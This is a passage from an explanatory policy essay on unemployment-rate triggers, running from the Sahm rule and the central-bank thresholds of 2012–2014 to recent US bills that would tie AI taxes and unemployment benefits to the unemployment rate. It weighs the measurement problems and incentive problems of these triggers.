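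Sahm also offered a weaker version, in which the trigger would only start a vote in Congress on a plan prepared in advance. This would let legislators decide the timing, but Congress can easily ignore a trigger that only calls for it to consider a bill, as it has with the Medicare funding warning.

### The signal of July 2024

In July 2024 the three-month average unemployment rate reached 4.13%, 0.53 points above its low of 3.60%, which triggered the Sahm rule. Daniel (2024) reported in *This recession indicator is flashing red* that Sahm herself thought this time could be different. She was right to be cautious, since by April 2026 the dating committee had still not declared a recession for 2024 or 2025 (DatasetIQ, *The Sahm Rule Explained*, 2026).

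The unemployment rate can rise without anyone losing a job, as Marketplace's *How reliable is the Sahm rule as a recession indicator?* (2024) explained. If 40 people in a labour force of 1,000 are unemployed, the rate is 4%. If six newcomers then start looking for work, the rate rises to 46 ÷ 1,006, or 4.6%, which is enough to trigger the Sahm rule. High immigration increased the number of job seekers in 2023 and 2024.

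The signal was wrong about a recession but more accurate about the labour market. In early 2026, Sahm wrote in *A Year With No Jobs*, a post in her newsletter Stay-At-Home Macro, that revised data would show notably weaker employment in the summer and autumn of 2024 than first reported. The unemployment rate had reflected that weakness before the job count did.

Whether such an error matters depends on what the trigger sets off. The payments Sahm proposed would have cost about $200 billion in 2024, when the economy was still growing. In August of that year AEI, a think tank that generally favours limited government, complained that several Democratic bills would have paid out anti-recession benefits based on unemployment figures at the time.

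A change trigger can also miss a slow deterioration. Sahm noted in early 2026 that unemployment had risen by nearly one percentage point in three years. A steady rise at that pace adds only a third of a point in any 12 months, so it would never meet the test, however high unemployment got. Sahm told Fortune (2026) that she was worried about people who couldn't find work because companies had stopped hiring, and that policymakers might overlook them while watching for the official signs of a recession.

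### A version for the statute book

The *Unemployment Insurance Modernization and Recession Readiness Act* (S. 2312) would add Sahm's test to Extended Benefits. U.S. Senator Ron Wyden and six colleagues introduced it in July 2025. A year later, the Congressional Research Service still listed it among introduced bills.

Under the bill, any of several triggers would be enough to start the benefits in a state:

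- The state's own three-month average unemployment is 5.5% or more.
- The national average is 5.5% or more, which switches on every state.
- The national average is at least 0.5 points above its low in the past year, which also switches on every state.
- The state's insured rate is 5% or more, with no look-back test. People on extended benefits would now count towards this rate.

The number of extra weeks would rise with unemployment: 13 at 5.5%, 26 at 6.5%, 39 at 7.5% and 52 at 8.5%. California would therefore have had 52 weeks in May 2012, when it actually lost the programme. The federal government would pay the full cost, so states would no longer save money by staying out. The Bureau of Labor Statistics would have to state in each monthly jobs report whether the 0.5-point test was met, so no official could delay declaring it.

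The bill also has stronger safeguards against ending benefits too early. Once the change trigger was on, it would stay on until the national average had fallen for two months in a row, was below 5.5%, and was less than 1.5 points above its level when the trigger fired. If the trigger fired at 3.5%, it could not switch off until the average was below 5%. After it switched off, claimants with weeks of benefits left could keep using them for up to six months.

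In July 2024 this version would have set off the same false alarm as Sahm's original, but at a much lower cost. Extended benefits go only to people who have been out of work long enough to exhaust their regular benefits, and there are fewer of them when there is no recession. The programme is therefore still partly an automatic stabilizer after a threshold has switched it on.

The fixed level of 5.5% is harder to defend. National unemployment stayed above it from late 1974 until 1988, through two recoveries, so the programme would have been on everywhere for more than thirteen years. Congress would probably have rewritten it long before then. The old look-back test prevented such long activations, but it also cut off California. A test comparing unemployment with, say, its ten-year average might avoid both problems but would be harder to explain.

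### The Federal Reserve's 6.5% and the Bank of England's 7%

Central banks have used unemployment thresholds to shape expectations about interest rates. By 2012 the Federal Reserve had cut its main interest rate almost to zero, but it could still encourage borrowing by persuading people that the rate would stay there. This is the sort of promise about future policy that Kydland and Prescott had in mind. In December 2012 the Fed said that it would not raise the rate while unemployment was above 6.5%, as long as it expected inflation to be no higher than 2.5% one to two years ahead and the public's longer-term inflation expectations remained stable.

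Unemployment was then 7.7%, and officials' forecasts implied that it would reach 6.5% in about mid-2015. By December 2013 it had fallen to 6.7%, partly because people had stopped looking for work and so no longer counted as unemployed. That month the Fed said it would probably keep its interest rate near zero until "well past" the time unemployment fell below 6.5%. In March 2014 it dropped the threshold and said it would consider a wide range of information. Unemployment fell below 6.5% in April, more than a year ahead of the forecast.

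The Bank of England's forecast was further off. In August 2013, when unemployment was 7.8%, the Bank said it would not raise its interest rate from 0.5% until unemployment had fallen to 7%, with exceptions for high expected inflation, unstable inflation expectations and threats to the financial system. It expected unemployment to reach 7% around the middle of 2016. By January 2014 the published unemployment rate was already 7.1%, because employers had hired many more people than the Bank thought the growth in output would require. In February the Bank replaced the threshold with a broader judgement about spare capacity. Unemployment fell below 7% in figures published that April, more than two years earlier than the Bank had expected.

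Both banks redefined the rule just as unemployment neared the threshold, but neither broke its promise. They had promised only not to raise rates before unemployment reached the threshold, and the Fed's chairman, Ben Bernanke, had stressed that the threshold was not a trigger. Dropping the number was easy because nobody had to carry out a burdensome response.

It also allowed both banks to keep rates low, which they still thought was right for the economy. The Fed did not raise rates until December 2015, when unemployment was 5%, and the Bank of England did not until November 2017, when it was 4.3%. If the Bank had bound itself to raise rates at 7%, it would have had to do so in spring 2014, when it still thought the economy had room to grow.

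## Proposals to trigger AI policy by the unemployment rate

The Federal Reserve and the Bank of England each dropped an unemployment threshold once the rate came close to it. American politicians now want to tie AI policy to the same statistic. They worry that AI could destroy jobs faster than Congress can agree on a response, so they want to write one in advance and have the unemployment rate trigger it. None of their proposals has become law. Any bill that Congress has not passed when its term ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

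### The proposals

The most detailed proposal is H.R. 10044, the AI Tax and Work Protection Act, which would tax large AI companies at rates that rise with unemployment. Representative Greg Casar of Texas and two other Democrats introduced it on 6 August 2026, and it went to two House committees, according to U.S. Congress' *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026). The tax would pay for a new agency, the Work Protection Administration, which would give states, cities, colleges and nonprofits grants to hire people. PolicyRisk's summary of the bill, *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, lists 17 fields for these jobs, from child care to local news. The jobs would have to be full-time and come with health insurance and at least 12 weeks of paid family and medical leave.

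Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii planned a bill that would start an "automatic, whole of government response" if unemployment exceeded 5.5% for two quarters, according to Axios' *Schatz plots AI jobs bills*. He does not appear to have introduced it by early December.

In October Senator Ron Wyden released a successor to S. 2312, his earlier bill to reform Extended Benefits. The new bill would pay unemployment benefits for 52 weeks when the unemployment rate reached 8.5%, according to *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears* (Blake, 2026). Two other proposals contain triggers without numbers. Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, has proposed an "AI Dividend" that would depend on labour-force participation, wages and productivity. In an April 2026 policy paper, OpenAI proposed that benefits expand once displacement passed thresholds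 that it did not define.

| Proposal | Indicator | Threshold | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| H.R. 10044 | U-4, a slightly broader unemployment rate | Above 5% | Higher tax rates on AI companies, to pay for jobs |
| Schatz's planned bill | Unemployment rate | Above 5.5% for two quarters | Agencies give priority to employment |
| Wyden's draft | Unemployment rate | 8.5% | Benefits last 52 weeks |
| Bores's AI Dividend | Participation, wages and productivity | No numbers reported | Payments to the public |
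| OpenAI's paper | Measures of displacement | Undefined | Larger benefits |

OpenAI and Bores do not specify the number that would set off their triggers, which is the part people would argue over. Someone who proposes a trigger without a number expresses support for help in some future emergency, but postpones the argument about what counts as an emergency until one arrives.

Schatz's bill sets a numerical trigger, but the response it requires is vague. Grant and loan programmes, regulators and policymakers would have to prioritise the effects on employment in their decisions. An agency could comply by adding a paragraph about jobs to decisions it was going to make anyway. Presidents have mostly ignored the Medicare funding warning, which has a similar weakness.

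### A tax on the larger of two amounts

H.R. 10044 would calculate each company's tax in two ways and charge whichever came out higher:

tax = the larger of (a × T) and (b × R).

T is the market value of the tokens that the company's models process. R is what customers pay for its AI services, plus certain dealings with affiliated companies. While U-4 is 5% or less, a is 2% and b is 3%. Above 5%, both rise under formulas in the bill. At the starting rates, the token calculation gives the higher tax only when T is more than 1.5 times R.

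Casar told the New York Times that he wanted two measures to stop companies "gaming the system by rapidly changing the definition of a token", in an interview excerpted in TaxProf Blog's *NY Times*. The bill taxes the tokens' value, so changing the definition should have little effect on the tax owed, since a token that holds twice as much text should sell for about twice the price. The danger would be serious if the tax were a fixed sum per token, because a company could then halve its tax by putting twice as much text into each token.

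The two measures are more useful against a company that disguises its revenue. Suppose a company earns $8 billion from AI services and processes tokens worth $10 billion. It would owe $240 million on the revenue or $200 million on the tokens, so it pays the larger amount, $240 million. If it bundles half of its AI services with office software and records that $4 billion as software sales, the tax on its AI revenue drops to $120 million. But it still owes $200 million on its tokens, so it saves only $40 million.

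A company would also have to understate the value of its tokens to escape both calculations. It might be able to do this where there is no comparable sale, such as with a free chatbot or a model that only its own engineers use. The Treasury would write the detailed rules and probably spend much of its time on these cases.

In The American Prospect's *Tax AI to Create Jobs* (May 2026), Casar had suggested measuring tokens and computing power. The bill replaces computing power with revenue, which is an improvement because accountants and auditors already check companies' revenue, while nobody outside a developer can reliably verify its computing power.

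Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, need a separate rule because their developer may have no sales to tax. The Office of Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026) explains that the company running such a model would pay the tax if it used the model to reduce its workforce costs. This part of the tax is the easiest to avoid, because a company could say it had adopted the model to answer customers faster and had not replaced the staff who left afterwards.

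The bill would also let the Treasury suspend or adjust the tax in an extraordinary national emergency. This would be useful in a pandemic like that of 2020, when unemployment reached 14.8% in April, which would have raised the tax rates steeply for a reason unrelated to AI. But very high unemployment caused by AI could also qualify as a national emergency, and AI companies would then be asking for relief just when the tax was meant to raise the most. The Treasury secretary, whom the president can dismiss, would make the decision.

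### What the tax could pay for

Serena Booth, a computer scientist at Brown University who supports the bill, argues that the tax will raise little if AI does not replace many workers, and will be badly needed if it does. She is roughly right that revenue would rise with need, but the amount raised may not match the amount needed.

One per cent of the American labour force is about 1.7 million people. If a public job costs $60,000 a year with benefits, employing them all would cost about $103 billion a year. A 3% tax on AI revenue would raise that much only if the revenue were $3.4 trillion, far more than AI companies earn today. If taxable revenue were $300 billion, the rate would have to be 34%. How steeply the tax rates rise above 5% unemployment therefore matters much more than where they start.

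In his May article, Casar pointed to the fund that American telephone companies pay into to subsidise service for poor households. No threshold triggers the charge, and regulators adjust it every quarter to raise the amount the fund needs. An AI tax built this way would rise and fall with the cost of the jobs programme rather than with the unemployment rate.

The tax is also meant to discourage companies from replacing people. Casar argues that the tax system rewards automation because employers pay payroll tax on wages but no similar tax on software. The Tax Foundation, which opposes AI taxes, replies that companies can deduct wages in full right away but have often had to spread deductions for equipment over several years. Both descriptions are accurate, and which effect is larger depends on the equipment and the year's tax law.

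At its starting rates, though, the tax would hardly affect an employer's decision to replace a worker with AI. An employer pays about $7,650 in payroll tax on a $100,000 salary, so replacing that employee with $20,000 of AI services would save $87,650 before the new tax. The new tax would add $600 to the employer's costs if the AI company passed on all of it.

### Who counts as unemployed

The headline unemployment rate (U-3) is the number of unemployed people divided by the labour force. The labour force is everyone who has a job plus everyone who counts as unemployed. To count as unemployed, a person without a job must usually be available for work and have looked for it in the past four weeks.

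U-4 adds "discouraged" workers to both the numerator and the denominator of the unemployment rate. These people want a job and have looked for one in the past year, but have not looked in the past four weeks because they think there is no work for them. The participation rate is the share of adults in the labour force, and the employment rate is the share of adults who have a job.

In a hypothetical town of 1,000 adults, 600 work, 25 are unemployed and 375 are neither working nor looking. U-3 and U-4 are both 4%. If AI then replaces 20 of the workers, the effect on the two rates depends on what those 20 people do next.

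| What the 20 workers do | U-3 | U-4 | Participation | Employment rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the layoffs | 4.0% | 4.0% | 62.5% | 60% |
| Keep looking for work | 7.2% | 7.2% | 62.5% | 58% |
| Stop looking because they think there are no jobs | 4.1% | 7.2% | 60.5% | 58% |
| Retire early, or care for relatives | 4.1% | 4.1% | 60.5% | 58% |
| Take other jobs at half the pay | 4.0% | 4.0% | 62.5% | 60% |

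If the workers stop looking for jobs, the headline unemployment rate barely changes, and only because the labour force has shrunk, so Schatz's trigger would miss them. U-4 includes discouraged workers, so it would count them for a while, which is a good reason for Casar to choose it. But people who have not looked for work in the past year no longer count as discouraged, so in a long slump U-4 would gradually miss them too.

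The employment rate falls whenever people lose work and do not find other jobs. It also falls as a population ages, so the rate for all adults is a poor trigger. *A Plan for Economic Security in an AI Future*, an anonymous proposal, suggests using the rate for people aged 25 to 54. That rate has been around 80% for the past 30 years, apart from clear falls in the financial crisis and the pandemic. It would be a better trigger than either unemployment rate for detecting people leaving work for good.

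No figure in the table measures how many workers took a large pay cut, though this may be a common outcome. In Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI’s workforce impacts* (2026), experts said that AI's biggest effect may be to change people's tasks at work rather than to cause mass unemployment.

### The triggers since 1970

Schatz's rule can be read as applying when average unemployment is above 5.5% in both the current quarter and the one before. Based on monthly rates from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, it would then have applied in about 120 of the 224 quarters from 1970 to 2025, slightly more than half, even though AI caused none of this unemployment. The count is approximate because a few quarters were almost exactly at 5.5%.

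The longest stretch would have run from late 1974 to early 1988, when the same 5.5% threshold would also have kept S. 2312's extended benefits in effect. A government required to treat employment as an emergency for that long would have stopped paying attention to the requirement.

A trigger based on the change in the unemployment rate does better. The Sahm test requires the rate to rise half a percentage point from its low of the past year. In today's revised figures, the rate met this test in about a quarter of the months from 1970 to 2025. The table compares the two rules in the eight recessions of that period.

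| Recession began | 5.5% for two quarters | Rise of half a point |
|---|---|---|
| December 1969 | End of March 1971 | Early 1970 |
| November 1973 | End of 1974 | Mid-1974 |
| January 1980 | Already on | Early 1980 |
| July 1981 | Already on | Late 1981 |
| July 1990 | End of 1990 | Autumn 1990 |
| March 2001 | End of June 2002 | Mid-2001 |
| December 2007 | End of 2008 | Early 2008 |
| February 2020 | End of September 2020 | April 2020 |

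In the recession that began in 2001, Schatz's rule would have triggered seven months after the economy started growing again. In 2008, it would have triggered after the worst of that autumn's financial panic. Waiting for two full quarters protects against an unusual monthly figure, but it is a long delay for people who have lost their jobs.

The change trigger, by contrast, would have switched off in mid-2010, when unemployment was still about 9.5%. It also fired in 2024 without a recession. Under either rule, unemployment caused by a fall in house prices or a virus would count the same as unemployment caused by AI.

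U-4 usually runs about a quarter of a point above the headline unemployment rate, so it passes Casar's 5% threshold when headline unemployment is only about 4.7%. Headline unemployment has been at least that high in more than half of all months since 1994, when the current U-4 series begins. If H.R. 10044 had been law throughout that period, AI companies would have paid more than the starting rates most of the time.

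At the end of 2025 the headline rate was 4.4%, more than a point below Schatz's line and four points below the level for Wyden's 52 weeks. U-4, however, was within about a third of a point of the level that would raise Casar's tax. The Sahm measure was at about a third of a point, with half a point needed. The United States has no unemployment rate for October 2025 because the government shutdown that autumn stopped the household survey. A law with an unemployment trigger needs to specify what happens when there is no figure, particularly since Congress can cause a shutdown by failing to agree on a budget.

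### Does AI have to be the cause?

The tax rates in Casar's bill follow U-4, whatever has caused the unemployment, although he described the tax to the New York Times as one that "ramps up if A.I. starts to cause significant job loss".

The cause of a job loss hardly matters for benefits, since someone laid off in a recession has the same rent to pay as someone replaced by software. The Economic Policy Institute's *A pro-worker AI policy playbook* argues for a stronger safety net for workers who lose a job "for any reason". An unemployment trigger suits that aim because, even if AI had not caused the rise in unemployment, the money would still go to people who were out of work.

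If an oil shock raised unemployment to 7%, H.R. 10044 would raise taxes on AI companies even though they had not caused the unemployment and higher AI prices would not reduce it. The government's need for money could justify taxing a growing industry like AI, but it gives no reason to link that tax to unemployment.

Wyden's draft would tie longer unemployment benefits to the unemployment rate and offer them to people who had lost work for any reason. The Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026) describes a separate programme, Transition Wages, that would help workers displaced by AI while they retrain. Blake reports up to 26 additional weeks of support. Transition Wages would not depend on a rise in the national rate, so it could help a few thousand translators in a year when other workers were finding work easily.

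The difficulty is that somebody then has to decide who lost a job to AI. The United States tried this for foreign trade with Trade Adjustment Assistance, which offered workers retraining and longer income support if the Labor Department certified that imports had contributed to their layoffs. Officials had to investigate each petition, and workers who lost their jobs for other reasons got only ordinary benefits. Congress let the programme lapse in 2022.

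AI's effect on jobs is harder to trace than that of imports. A company may lay off 100 people because sales have dropped, then find that it can manage without them because the remaining staff use AI. A translation agency that has never used AI may close because its customers now translate with AI themselves. Other companies stop hiring graduates without laying anyone off.

### What companies would report

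Several bills would collect evidence on whether AI is causing unemployment. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced one in November 2025 that would make large companies and federal agencies report how AI was affecting their layoffs and hiring, according to Axios' *Hawley and Warner introduce AI jobs bill* (2025). The Labor Department would have to publish a report within 60 days of the end of each quarter, as Built In notes. U.S. Congress' *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (2026), a House bill with almost the same name, followed in June 2026. Another bipartisan bill, the AI Workforce PREPARE Act, would improve federal tracking of layoffs in which AI was a "substantial factor", as Osmonbekov reported.

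These bills would give researchers useful data, but the figures would come from companies with reasons to distort them. Blaming job cuts on AI sounds better to investors than blaming weak sales, because it makes a company seem modern and efficient rather than in trouble. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find jobs, counted about 55,000 American job cuts in 2025 for which employers had cited AI, under 5% of all the cuts it counted.

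Employers may have the opposite incentive on an official form. In March 2025, New York added a question about automation to the notices that employers must file before large layoffs. No company answered yes in the first few months. Some may have had nothing to report, but an employer gains nothing by ticking the box, and doing so might attract reporters, regulators or a lawsuit.

The incentives would be stronger if money depended on whether layoffs were attributed to AI. If reported AI layoffs raised a tax, AI companies and their customers would want low figures. If workers "displaced by AI" were entitled to 26 more weeks of support, they would want that label, and an employer that did not have to pay for those weeks could agree to it to please departing staff. The same layoffs could then be attributed to AI in the benefit claims but not in the tax figures.

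The unemployment rate is largely free of this problem because no single company can move it, but it doesn't directly measure the condition that people care about. A count of AI layoffs would come much closer, though its accuracy would depend on the companies that had to pay when it rose. That is a strong reason to use company layoff reports for research and not as a trigger.

Government surveys are a safer way to learn about causes, because respondents' tax bills would not depend on their answers. In June, three senators introduced the AI DATA Act, which would modernise federal labour surveys (Office of Sen. Todd Young, *Young, Kelly, Banks Introduce Bill to Track, Inform AI's Impact*, 2026). H.R. 10044 would also give the Bureau of Labor Statistics $20 million a year from 2027 to 2031 to study AI's effects on work, including lower pay, shorter hours and more temporary jobs. A statistician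 could compare occupations that use AI heavily with similar ones that do not. The resulting estimate would have a margin of error and would probably arrive too late to start a benefit payment.

### Falling wages without unemployment

The most severe economic scenarios might not involve unemployment. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, Korinek and Suh model work as tasks of differing complexity, with computers gradually taking over increasingly complex ones. This automation makes labour less scarce, but investment in machines and buildings makes the remaining workers more productive. Whether wages rise or fall depends on whether automation or investment proceeds faster.

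If there is no limit to how complex human tasks can be, automation may never catch up, and wages can keep rising. Korinek and Suh also consider scenarios in which AI can do every human task within 20 years or within five, and wages rise for a time and then collapse. The model assumes that wages adjust until everyone has work, so its unemployment rate never changes. This is a simplification, since many people would stop working if work paid very little, but it shows how an unemployment trigger could miss even a collapse in wages.

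Bores's three indicators suit this possibility better, because large-scale automation should raise productivity while wages and participation fall. In Korinek and Suh's scenarios, wages alone would be a poor warning because they keep rising until quite late.

However, a trigger based on those three indicators might well have given a false alarm during the banking crisis. In 2009 and 2010, American productivity rose quickly because employers had cut jobs faster than output. Labor force participation fell and wages barely grew. Requiring the pattern to last for, say, three years would screen out most recessions, but in the fastest scenario that would leave only two years before AI could do everything.

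### Acting early or waiting

Casar argues for acting now as insurance against mass job loss. He wrote in May that he hoped the forecasts were wrong, but would rather prepare unnecessarily than be unprepared for a crisis. *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation*, published by Equitable Growth, also holds that uncertainty about the pace of job losses does not justify failing to help workers today. Casar also expects a tax to become harder to pass the longer Congress waits, as AI companies grow richer and more politically powerful.

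Those who favor waiting can point to Blake's report in late October that AI had caused no major job displacement and that AI-related cuts were mostly in the technology industry. GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI’s Labor Market Impacts* warns that overreacting could waste resources, but also that preparing too little could leave workers without support.

Some economists also doubt that a special tax on AI is the right tool at any level of unemployment. Leddy, in *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*, cites Elena Patel and Tracy Gordon of the Brookings Institution, who expect such a tax to slow AI adoption and achieve much less than its supporters hope. They would instead tax income from capital more heavily in general, since most of the gains from AI are likely to go to the owners of capital. That would raise money from AI's success without having to define a token.

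A trigger ought to settle this disagreement, as if-then commitments were supposed to do for AI safety. People who expect AI to cause no job losses can accept a tax increase that they think will never happen. But this works only if the trigger stays off when they are right. Casar's threshold is so low that ordinary recessions and many ordinary years would cross it, so the tax increase in H.R. 10044 will almost certainly happen even if the sceptics are right about AI.

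Much of the preparation does not need a trigger. Congress made its 2020 unemployment benefit supplement a flat sum partly because many states' old computer systems could not calculate a percentage of each person's former wage. As a result, some low-paid workers received more than they had earned. States could replace those systems now at a modest cost, and the new ones would be useful in the next recession whether or not AI contributed to it.
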